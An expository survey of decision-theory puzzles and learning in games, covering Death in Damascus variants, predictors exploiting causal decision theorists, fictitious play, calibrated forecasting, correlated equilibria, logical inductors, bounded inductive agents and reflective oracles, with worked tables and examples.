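Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a merchant who, for a small fee, lets the man choose his city by a fair coin toss. Death can predict whether the man will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land. Lu's *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation that defends causal decision theory, sets out Ahmed's argument that a causal decision theorist will never pay.

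The argument also works with the numbers above. Suppose the fee is 1. With the coin, the man survives half the time and makes the trip half the time, so the toss is worth 50 − 5 − 1 = 44. Let p be his probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Staying is worth 100p and going is worth 90 − 100p. These add up to 90 whatever p is, so at least one is worth 45 or more, and the toss always looks worse than one of the cities.

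But if Death is right 90% of the time about people who choose for themselves, those who stay get 10 on average and those who go get 0, while those who buy the toss get 44. An evidential decision theorist would pay up to 35 for the toss.

Lu objects that the story needs an explanation of how Death can predict people so well but can't predict a coin. He argues that tossing the coin seems less obviously right once one tries to supply that explanation. For an agent that runs a fixed program, one simple explanation is that Death runs a copy of the program in advance, and the coin isn't part of the program.

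Schwarz thinks the result depends on whether Death can also foresee how an undecided agent breaks the tie. *Dicing with death* goes through the four possibilities. If travel is free, survival is worth 100 and Death makes no mistakes about what he can foresee, the average results are as follows.

| Death foresees the tie-break | Death foresees the coin | Agent that stays undecided | Evidential decision theorist |
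|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 50 | 50 minus the fee |
| no | yes | 50 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 50 minus the fee |
| yes | yes | 0 | 0 |

In the first two cases, remaining undecided is the better policy. Ahmed's objection depends on the third case, where Schwarz argues that causal decision theory doesn't recommend indecision after all. An agent that knows Death foresees the tie-break expects to die if it stays undecided, so every definite option looks better than its present state. But if it becomes sure it will buy the toss, going straight to a city looks better because it saves the fee, so no state is stable. Schwarz is unsure whether decision theory has no answer here or should rank the unstable states, in which case buying the toss comes first. He also doubts that buying is obviously right. If buying the toss meant losing both arms, a man who was fairly sure he would choose it would have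 good reason to go straight to Aleppo instead, where he would have an even chance of surviving and keep his arms.

For a deterministic program, the answer in the first column depends on whether Death has enough time to compute the tie-break.

### Paying a dollar for 75 cents

The man in Damascus can't avoid his appointment. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, construct a similar problem in which the agent could walk away at no cost but pays to take part.

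A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 into each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with 75% probability. The buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

Suppose first that the buyer is sure she predicted he would buy one of the boxes. Exactly one box then contains $3, and his expected gains depend on which purchase he thinks she predicted.

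| Probability that she predicted box 1 | Expected gain from box 1 | Expected gain from box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 70% | −$0.10 | $1.10 |
| 90% | −$0.70 | $1.70 |

Whatever the buyer believes about her prediction, he must think at least one of the boxes has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing money, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying that box. If he thinks she may have predicted that he would buy nothing, the boxes look even better, because both would then contain money. A buyer who follows causal decision theory therefore always buys one.

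The box he buys is empty whenever the seller predicted his choice correctly. It contains $3 only 25% of the time, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and he loses an average of 25 cents. He values the box by what he believed before he chose it, which may be a mistake, because once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The seller doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If she is right 55% of the time about which box he will buy, she can put $2.10 into the other one instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents, but he loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are predictable enough for this. One online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

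They also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes, and he knows he will buy one on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. An evidential decision theorist would also pay if he knew he would follow causal decision theory on Tuesday.

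LessWrong's page on *Death in Damascus* describes a similar loss in the original story. When the man chooses a city, he may also buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. If he thinks his chance of survival is about one half, the ticket seems worth $5.50. After choosing his city, he is almost sure that Death will be there, so he will sell the ticket back for a cent.

### Ways out for the buyer

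The most direct defence is that nobody could predict a causal decision theorist well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a seller with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, however the program works. A defender would then have to say that no deterministic program can follow causal decision theory, a position Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

A buyer who chose by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would find $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But causal decision theory never gives him a reason to prefer the toss to both box 1 and box 2. Even if he is indifferent, he could pick by alphabetical order instead. If box 1 always contains an extra cent, he may not even be indifferent. The seller can also discourage tossing by watching for a coin and emptying both boxes when she sees one. Tossing then causes a loss, so the buyer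 chooses without the coin.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the assumption that the buyer should act on the beliefs he had before deliberating. Schwarz thinks an option must still look best at the time of choice, and none does. If the buyer expects to take box 1, box 2 looks better, and if he expects to take neither, both boxes look full. He should stay undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee how he will break the tie, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can, the problem has no stable solution, and Schwarz thinks causal decision theory then doesn't license buying a box. This removes the argument that the theory recommends a loss, but it also leaves a predictable program with no instructions for Tuesday.

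Schwarz finds a case by J. Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in a cycle. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it and −$100 in the one before it. If the agent expects to keep its box, the next one seems to contain $100 more. If it expects to swap, its present box seems to contain −$100 and the next one $0, again a difference of $100. So it pays the $60 either way and ends up with an empty box, whereas an agent that kept its first box would have broken even. The decision to swap is stable, so the agent can't avoid the loss by staying undecided in the second stage.

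Other replies change how the agent evaluates its options. On Tuesday, the buyer could follow the plan he would have liked to commit to on Monday. This saves the 20 cents, but it doesn't help with the original offer, which involves only one decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider letting the buyer use more than one probability distribution. He could use one in which box 1 is probably empty and another in which box 2 is, and judge each box by the distribution that is worse for it. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so he buys neither.

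Risk aversion can have a similar effect. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, applies it to Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's Frustrater problem, in which an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. If the predictor expects the agent to take a box, she puts $100 in the other one. If she expects it to take the envelope, she puts $50 in each box. To the agent, at least one box always seems to be worth $50 or more on average, but if it is unsure where the money is, it may sensibly prefer a certain $40. Solomon accepts that risk aversion can't solve all the problems of causal decision theory. It also gives limited protection against the seller of the boxes. A seller who predicts correctly 95% of the time can promise almost $20 instead of $3 and still make a profit, and even a cautious buyer may pay a dollar for what looks like an even chance of winning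 that much.

The remaining option is to abandon causal decision theory. Evidential decision theorists buy no box and keep their money. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) proposes functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best result. If Death's prediction depends on that procedure, the agent expects him to be right about either city, so it stays in Damascus and saves the cost of the trip.

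## Two learners that predict each other in a repeated game

The seller of the boxes predicts the buyer, but the buyer has no chance to learn the seller's habits. In a repeated game, both players can learn. Each forecasts the other's next choice from the earlier rounds and plays the best reply to that forecast. In matching pennies, both forecasts can't be right in the same round, because a player loses if the other foresees its choice. If deterministic learners still showed heads half the time in an unpredictable order, they would have learned the mixed strategy of the Nash equilibrium without a source of randomness.

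### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is the most famous learning rule for games. Each player uses the frequencies of the other's past actions as the probabilities of the other's next action, and takes the action with the best expected payoff. In matching pennies, Even therefore shows the side that Odd has shown more often, and Odd shows the side that Even has shown less often. The table gives the first twelve rounds if both players show heads whenever the other's record is tied. A record of 3–1 means three heads and one tails.

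| Round | Odd's record | Even shows | Even's record | Odd shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0 | heads | 0–0 | heads | Even |
| 2 | 1–0 | heads | 1–0 | tails | Odd |
| 3 | 1–1 | heads | 2–0 | tails | Odd |
| 4 | 1–2 | tails | 3–0 | tails | Even |
| 5 | 1–3 | tails | 3–1 | tails | Even |
| 6 | 1–4 | tails | 3–2 | tails | Even |
| 7 | 1–5 | tails | 3–3 | heads | Odd |
| 8 | 2–5 | tails | 3–4 | heads | Odd |
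| 9 | 3–5 | tails | 3–5 | heads | Odd |
| 10 | 4–5 | tails | 3–6 | heads | Odd |
| 11 | 5–5 | heads | 3–7 | heads | Even |
| 12 | 6–5 | heads | 4–7 | heads | Even |

After twelve rounds, Even has shown heads five times and Odd seven times, and each has won six rounds. The four possible outcomes come in stretches, each one round longer than the one before: one round in which both show heads, two in which only Even does, three in which neither does, and four in which only Odd does. The cycle then starts again with five rounds in which both show heads.

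By round 990, Even has shown heads 473 times (47.8%), and the share keeps approaching one half. But Even's latest run of tails is 87 rounds long. A bystander who always guessed that Even would repeat its last choice would have been wrong only 21 times.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies in fictitious play converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss. But a player who uses fictitious play can still be exploited by an opponent who knows the rule. Odd could work out from its own past plays which side Even would show next, and show the other. Even would then alternate between heads and tails and lose every round, like the agent that predicts itself by counting.

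In other games, even the frequencies may not settle. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) discusses an example by Lloyd Shapley in which each player has three actions. Fictitious play cycles through six of the nine outcomes, staying longer and longer in each, and the frequencies never come close to the equilibrium.

### Why rational players may never learn to predict each other

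In the matching pennies example, each player's forecast approaches 50%, even though the record fully determines the other's next choice. A cleverer learning rule may not do better. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) prove that in some games no learning rule can make both players good predictors if both choose rationally.

The example is matching pennies with prizes. If both players show heads, Odd buys Even an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, Odd buys Even a milk shake. If the coins differ, Even buys Odd a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. The players' tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

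Suppose that both predict well and that each cares only about the current round. As in ordinary matching pennies, no pair of definite choices is stable, so at least one player must be choosing at random. But a rational player does this only if both sides of the coin have exactly the same expected value. If Odd thinks that Even will show heads with probability 0.127, for example, Odd's values for the prizes must satisfy

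0.127 × (buying a cone) + 0.873 × (eating chips) = 0.127 × (drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a shake).

Odd's forecast can depend only on the earlier rounds and on Odd's initial beliefs. Only finitely many histories can precede a given round, so Odd has finitely many possible forecasts. If Odd's tastes come from a continuous range, the probability that they exactly satisfy one of these equations is zero. So neither player ever chooses at random, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

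Players who care about later rounds are harder to analyze because they could follow elaborate conditional plans. Foster and Young show that if both predicted well for long enough, neither could expect to gain more than a little from the rest of the game. Both would then have to choose at random for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact coincidence among the payoffs. The theorem applies when a small random amount is added to each payoff of a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

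This result depends on a strict standard of prediction. Foster and Young require the average squared difference between a player's forecasts and the probabilities that the opponent actually uses for its next move to go to zero. A deterministic opponent uses only probabilities of 0 and 1, so a forecast of 50% is wrong by one half every time, even if no efficient observer could improve on it. By the same standard, someone who gives 50% to a far digit of pi being even is a bad predictor. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out deterministic players whose forecasts of each other are merely calibrated.

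It also does not contradict an earlier positive result. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule learn to predict each other, provided each starts by giving some positive probability to the strategy the other is really using. Foster and Young, following John Nachbar, reply that this condition is hard to meet. For example, if each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias, each will have a single best reply in almost every round, and will show heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. Neither is tossing a coin, so both have given the other's real strategy a probability of zero.

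### Forecasting something that reacts

Calibration is a weaker demand, but a deterministic forecaster can't always meet it either. Dawid and Oakes each published a proof of this in 1985. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, illustrate the problem using an agent who controls the weather and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Whenever the forecast is 30%, it rains, so the forecast is 70 points too low, and whenever the forecast is 60%, it stays dry, so the forecast is 60 points too high. The error is always at least 50 points. Keeping the forecasts secret doesn't help, because an agent with a copy of a deterministic forecasting program can compute them. The weather agent follows the same rule as Garrabrant's agent with a threshold of 1/2, with rain in place of going left.

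Foster and Vohra published one solution in 1998. The forecaster chooses its forecast at random, and the agent has to decide on the weather without knowing which forecast was drawn. Their 1997 paper outlines a proof based on regret. Suppose the forecaster can announce 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, which makes k = 11 possible forecasts. Its loss each day is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0. For each pair of forecasts, it tracks its regret, which is how much lower its total loss would have been if it had announced the second forecast every time it announced the first.

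Each day, the forecaster chooses the probabilities of its possible forecasts to satisfy a balance condition. For every forecast, its probability times the total regret for not replacing it with others must equal the sum, over the other forecasts, of each one's probability times the regret for not replacing it with this one. Foster and Vohra prove that no regret then exceeds √(2kT) after T days, where k is the number of possible forecasts, whatever the agent does. With eleven forecasts and 10,000 days, the bound is about 469, or less than 0.05 per day, and the bound per day goes to zero as T grows.

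A forecaster with so little regret must be nearly calibrated. If it rained on half the days with a 30% forecast, announcing 50% on those days would have lowered the average squared error by (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. The regret would grow in proportion to the number of such days, which is faster than the bound allows if the forecaster uses 30% regularly. A finer list of forecasts reduces the remaining calibration error.

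### Deterministic forecasts and continuous tests

The other solution keeps the forecaster deterministic and changes how one judges it. Foster and Hart describe a forecaster who says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. Judged separately, both forecasts are far off. But all 300 forecasts are close to 30%, and it rained on 90 days, exactly 30% of the total.

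Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2004), turn this idea into a definition. A test gives each forecast f a weight w(f) between 0 and 1, and the weight can't change abruptly as the forecast changes. For example, a test might count days with a forecast of 30% in full, days with 30.5% at half weight, and days with 31% or more not at all. Let fₜ be the forecast for day t, and let xₜ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster is weakly calibrated if, for every such test and every possible sequence of weather,

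(w(f₁)(x₁ − f₁) + … + w(f_T)(x_T − f_T)) / T → 0 as T → ∞.

Kakade and Foster construct a deterministic rule that meets this condition. For any tolerance, Foster and Hart find a deterministic rule that keeps a smoothed version of the calibration error within that tolerance in the long run, even against an agent who sees each forecast before acting. Their rule uses only a fixed number of recent rounds and selects each forecast from a finite list.

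If a trader buys w(f) shares whenever the price is f, its profit on day t is w(fₜ)(xₜ − fₜ), and the calibration error in the formula is its average daily profit. A weakly calibrated forecaster therefore sets prices from which no such trader can make a steady profit. The agent who controls the weather defeats ordinary calibration because an ordinary test can distinguish a forecast just below 50% from one just above it. Requiring w to be continuous removes that test, just as continuity excludes the sharp trader from a logical inductor's market. Both theories then use a fixed-point argument to find suitable forecasts.

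Forecasts can pass continuous tests even when the agent is predictable. Foster and Hart point out that the forecaster could say 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days, which would make every odd day dry and every even day rainy. The forecasts would pass because they are all close to 50% and it rains half the time, even though the weather follows a simple pattern. Their general rule can't produce lasting irregularity against this agent either. With a fixed memory and a finite list of forecasts, the forecaster and the agent can only be in finitely many situations, so the weather must eventually repeat itself. A logical inductor must also resist traders that look for patterns in the dates, so its prices near 50% imply something stronger about the choices.

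### Correlated equilibrium

Calibrated players reach a correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Robert Aumann, but not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium can be described using an umpire who draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a probability distribution that everyone knows. The umpire tells each player only that player's own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by disobeying while the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the umpire draws each player's action independently, so each player learns nothing about the others' actions from its own instruction.

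Matching pennies has only one correlated equilibrium. Let the umpire draw two heads with probability a, heads for Even and tails for Odd with probability b, tails for Even and heads for Odd with probability c, and two tails with probability d. Each instruction gives one condition:

- Even obeys "heads" only if a ≥ b.
- Odd obeys "tails" only if b ≥ d.
- Even obeys "tails" only if d ≥ c.
- Odd obeys "heads" only if c ≥ a.

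Hence a ≥ b ≥ d ≥ c ≥ a, so all four probabilities are 1/4, as in the Nash equilibrium.

Foster and Vohra prove that if each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other and always takes the best reply, the frequencies of the joint outcomes get ever closer to the set of correlated equilibria. Whenever Even shows heads, Even's forecast of heads from Odd was at least 50%. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the share of heads that Odd shows in those rounds approaches the average forecast, which is also at least 50%. Heads is therefore, in the long run, a best reply to what Odd does in those rounds. The same argument applies to tails and to Odd, and together these conditions define a correlated equilibrium. In larger games, the proof uses the fact that if an action is a best reply to each of several forecasts, it is also a best reply to their average.

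The theorem requires each player to break ties by a fixed rule, such as always showing heads. Without this requirement, both players could forecast 50% every round and break the tie by showing heads on even-numbered rounds and tails on odd-numbered ones. Their forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but the coins would always match and Even would win every round.

Even with fixed tie-breaking, the theorem is only about frequencies. Foster and Vohra also prove that, in almost every game, calibrated players can reach any correlated equilibrium, and their proof has the players follow a deterministic sequence. In matching pennies, the players could repeat the cycle heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails, tails–heads forever. Even would forecast heads from Odd with a probability slightly above 50% before showing heads, and slightly below 50% before showing tails. Odd would do the reverse, and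 both would let the margins shrink to zero. The forecasts are calibrated because each player shows heads in half of the rounds in which the other shows heads, and in half of the rounds in which the other shows tails. But anyone who noticed the cycle could predict every coin from the previous round. Fictitious play goes through the same outcomes in the same order, but more and more slowly.

Kakade and Foster get from correlated equilibria to Nash equilibria by giving all players the same public forecast of every player's action. Each player privately rounds the forecast at random, then chooses a best reply to the result. In their weather example, an observer who sees a forecast of 0.8606 rounds it to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and to 0.86 otherwise. Because the rounding is private, the players' choices are independent given the forecast. A forecast that keeps recurring must also match the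 behaviour it leads to, so it has to be close to a Nash equilibrium. If the game has only one Nash equilibrium, the frequencies of play converge to a close approximation of it. The time this takes may grow exponentially with the number of players and actions.

In a simplified version for matching pennies, the public forecast is 50% heads for each player, and each player rounds it to 49% or 51% with equal probability. Even shows heads after rounding up and tails after rounding down, while Odd does the opposite. Both players behave like fair coins, but only because they use a random device to round the forecast.

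### Logical inductors as players

Alex Appel adapted Foster and Vohra's proof to logical inductors in a 2018 post, *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*. Each player has a logical inductor that prices every possible outcome of the day's round, such as "Even shows heads and Odd shows tails". The player takes the action whose expected payoff, conditional on taking it, is highest. It also explores, but the share of its choices that are exploratory tends to zero.

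Appel also needs to assume "no subjective dependencies", meaning that in the limit, the probabilities a player assigns to the others' moves don't depend on which of its own moves it conditions on. A correlated equilibrium requires that a player couldn't gain by changing its move while the others kept theirs. But these players compare conditional expectations, so a move can look good just because it is evidence that the opponent will do something favourable. The two ways of evaluating moves agree if a player's own move carries no information about the opponent's. The assumption can fail, for instance, when the opponent is powerful enough to work out the player's move in advance.

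The proof begins with any sequence of days along which the frequencies of the joint outcomes converge. Appel divides the possible prices into small regions with blurred edges, because traders can't react to a sharp boundary. If an action isn't a best reply anywhere in a region, the player learns to avoid it when prices are in that region, so the frequency of that combination tends to zero. In the other regions, calibration ties the frequency of each outcome to its price. By the independence assumption, these prices contain a single forecast of the opponent's move, and the action is approximately a best reply to it. The argument then continues as in Foster and Vohra's proof, and the approximation errors vanish as the regions shrink.

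In matching pennies, this implies that each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of the rounds in the long run. If this holds, neither inductor exploits the other, even without a source of randomness.

The "kinda" in the title is justified. One reader asked whether Appel could prove that the independence assumption holds in any non-trivial case, such as a game between perfectly symmetric players. The calibration step also seems to have a gap, because a logical inductor's calibration guarantees much less when the frequencies don't converge. This gap closes if the players learn the result of each round before they price the next one.

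Appel doesn't expect logical inductors to reach a Nash equilibrium in general. An equilibrium can be unstable, meaning that after any small deviation, the players' best replies lead further away from it.

### Taking turns at Chicken

Appel uses the game of Chicken to illustrate how two inductors might settle on a correlated equilibrium. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs below are an example, with A's listed first.

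| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose a trader with a large initial budget in A's market holds down the expected payoff of swerving on even days, and a trader in B's market does the same on odd days. A therefore goes straight on even days, and B learns to swerve. On odd days, they swap roles. The pattern can continue after those traders run out of money, because a driver that explores by going straight on the other's day to go straight still crashes, and so learns to keep swerving.

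Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. In the third, both choose at random. With the payoffs above, drivers who choose at random each go straight 10% of the time, crash in 1% of rounds, and get −0.1 on average. Drivers who take turns never crash, and each gets 0 on average. Taking turns is a correlated equilibrium in which the round number, instead of an umpire, determines who swerves. It is also a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, though not of a single round.

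Appel says he has no proof that logical inductors would behave this way, but he finds it very plausible. Any easily computed pattern of days could replace odd and even. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* similarly says that, outside well-controlled environments, it is hard to rule out that players have plenty of shared signals on which to coordinate.

In Chicken, two learners may become completely predictable, and both benefit from it. A shared calendar doesn't help in matching pennies, because if Even showed heads on every even day, Odd would learn to show tails on those days, and Even would have to change.

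### Bounded inductive agents

Appel's players have to estimate the value of outcomes of actions they rarely take. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this by judging an agent only on the rewards it receives. In each round, their agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those a computer can evaluate within a certain time. Each hypothesis specifies an option for the round and the reward to expect from it.

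A boundedly rational inductive agent, or bounded inductive agent for short, must meet two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. Second, it needs a reason to reject a hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds. The running total of the rewards it gets in these tests, minus the rewards the hypothesis promised, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

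For example, if a hypothesis promises 0.8 but yields 0.6, its total falls by 0.2 per test, so the agent may ignore it. If another hypothesis promises 0.5 and always yields 0.5, its total stays at 0 however often the agent tests it. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times, so from some point on the agent's own estimate must be at least 0.5. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.5 on average.

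This settles a decision problem that resembles the seller's boxes. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever option an agent expects to take, the other again looks better, so no deterministic agent can both know its choice in advance and always take the best option. A bounded inductive agent learns to take the first option with a frequency that tends to 1, because a simple hypothesis correctly predicts a reward of 1/2 for it. The agent therefore doesn't alternate between the options or need to randomise.

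Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. It pays the bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so even one that has lost all its money eventually gets another chance. But the total allowance per round goes to zero, and so does the average overestimate it could cause.

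### The value of a pseudorandom bet

These agents learn to value an unpredictable deterministic payoff as they would a random one. In one example, in round t the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of xₜ and a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of pi. If the agent can't predict these digits better than chance, it should choose the digit when xₜ is below 1/2 and the guaranteed reward when xₜ is above 1/2.

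This result follows from the two conditions. A hypothesis that recommends xₜ and promises a reward of xₜ always delivers it, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Since the agent can't predict the digits, it can't choose to test this hypothesis only when the digit is 0. The average reward in these tests is therefore 0.5, which is 0.01 more than promised. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, or similar ones that promise 0.499 or 0.4999, so its estimate must approach 1/2 or more. The agent must also actually receive the rewards it estimates, and because the digits are unpredictable, it can only do this by almost always taking the better option.

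The general theorem covers any option whose payoffs are pseudorandom to observers with a given time limit, in a sense close to the one used for logical inductors. If the agent works within that limit and such an option is always available, the agent earns at least the option's average payoff in the long run.

### Which outcomes two bounded inductive agents can reach

When two bounded inductive agents play a repeated game against each other, the theory rules out very few long-run outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each agent earns, on average in the long run, at least the highest reward it can guarantee itself by always playing one action. Conversely, for any distribution over joint outcomes that gives both players strictly more than this, there are bounded inductive agents whose play comes arbitrarily close to it. For example, they can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma,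 while players using fictitious play always end up defecting.

The result is weak for matching pennies. Suppose the winner of a round gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A player can lose whichever side they show, so their guaranteed reward is 0. Two bounded inductive agents could therefore play so that Even wins about 90% of the time, and Odd would lose an average of 0.8 pennies a round in the original game.

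The timing of Odd's tests keeps it from learning to do better. Suppose that in 90% of the rounds, the players follow a schedule on which Odd wins one round in ten. In the rest, one player tests hypotheses that promise more than its estimate, and the other happens to show the side that beats the one the hypothesis recommends. If Odd's estimate is 0.05, any hypothesis that promises more gets a reward of 0 every time Odd tests it, so Odd has a reason to reject them all. Odd also doesn't overestimate its reward, which averages at least 0.09. The proof uses random draws to choose when to run the tests, so that the hypotheses can't predict them, though Oesterheld and colleagues note that algorithmic randomness would work too.

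The theorem shows that such agents exist, but not that a pair of agents built with the auction would play this way. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether bounded inductive agents' frequencies of play converge to mixed Nash equilibria or correlated equilibria.

A stricter criterion could require the agent to have low regret, meaning that it could have earned little more with another option. If an agent can randomise independently of its opponent, it can keep its average regret close to zero, which rules out losing 90% of the rounds in this way. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can also minimise the reward. In their example, which is based on Newcomb's problem, p is the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more. Always taking option 1 earns 3/4, the highest possible average. But the agent's average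 regret is p²/4, which is lowest when it never takes option 1 and earns only 1/4. They also think that a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on whether the agent has a source of independent randomness.

Without changing the criterion, a designer can protect the agent by adding a third option, "show the side given by a far digit of pi". If neither the agent nor its opponent can predict these digits, this option wins half the time, and the theorem about pseudorandom payoffs guarantees the agent an average reward of at least 1/2. If both players have such an option and use different digits, each earns exactly 1/2 in the long run, because their rewards in each round add up to 1.

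## Reflective oracles: programs that ask what they will output

Learners need many rounds to discover how an opponent behaves. If Even and Odd are programs and each has the other's source code, each could try to predict the other in the first round by running the other's program, then choose the best reply. But Even's program would run Odd's, which would run Even's, and so on forever, so neither would ever show a coin. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) cites the game theorist Ken Binmore, who pointed out in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly only if it doesn't take part in the game.

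Unlimited speed doesn't help, because the loop has no end. Neither does a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells a program whether any ordinary program will ever finish. A player with a halting oracle can predict an ordinary program, but it can't always predict an opponent that also has one.

Game theory usually avoids the problem by treating the players as separate from the rest of the world and giving each a probability for every action. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players to be programs, like every other part of the environment. Their solution is a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

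### Doing the opposite of the oracle's answer

A program queries the oracle with a program M and a threshold p to find out whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M is certain to finish and output either 0 or 1, the oracle must answer as follows.

| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| above p | yes |
| below p | no |
| exactly p | yes or no, possibly at random |

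M may also consult the oracle, even about M itself. The oracle's answers are independent, even when the same question is repeated, so the probability of "yes" for each question completely describes an oracle.

A contrary program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle returns yes. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

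- If 1 − x is above 1/2, the oracle must say yes. Then x = 1 and the program never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is below 1/2, the oracle must say no. Then x = 0 and the program always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.

The only remaining possibility is x = 1/2. The oracle answers at random with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

With a different threshold p, the same argument shows that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly p. The program is Garrabrant's agent with an oracle in place of the logical inductor, but its probability is right from the first execution, not just in the long run.

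A program can't defeat the oracle by asking more often. Suppose it asks the question about itself twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)². This must again be 1/2, so the oracle answers yes about 29.3% of the time.

A program can still learn its own probability to any desired precision. When the contrary program asks the oracle about a threshold of 0.49, the answer is always yes, and for 0.51 it is always no. The program can keep halving this interval, but it can't confirm that the value is exactly 1/2, because a single random answer looks the same as a guaranteed one. Logical inductors and the 2013 probability function have a similar limit on exact self-knowledge.

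### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof uses two lists. One contains the oracle's probability of answering yes to each question, and the other contains each program's probability of outputting 1. Each list depends on the other, so Fallenstein and colleagues look for two lists that are consistent with each other.

They start with any pair of lists and update both. A program's new probability comes from looking one step ahead in its computation:

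- If the next step is an ordinary calculation, the program gets the old probability of the program that remains after that step.
- If the next step is a coin toss, it gets the average over the two continuations, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- If it consults the oracle, it gets the average weighted by the oracle's probabilities of yes and no.
- If it has finished, it gets 1 or 0 according to its output.

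The oracle's new probability of yes is 1 if the program's old probability is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If it equals the threshold, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed. The update therefore gives each pair a set of possible new pairs, and a pair that belongs to its own set describes a reflective oracle.

An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires each set to be convex, meaning it contains everything between any two of its members. The contrary program shows why this requires random answers. When x is below 1/2, the only allowed new answer is yes, and when x is above 1/2, it is no. At x = 1/2, every probability from 0 to 1 is allowed, including 1/2 itself. If the oracle had to give a definite answer there, the allowed answers would jump from 1 to 0 and no value of x would be consistent.

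The proof also covers programs that may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes, the oracle treats its probability of outputting 1 as some number between 0.3 and 0.5. In effect, the oracle divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, and the definition doesn't specify how.

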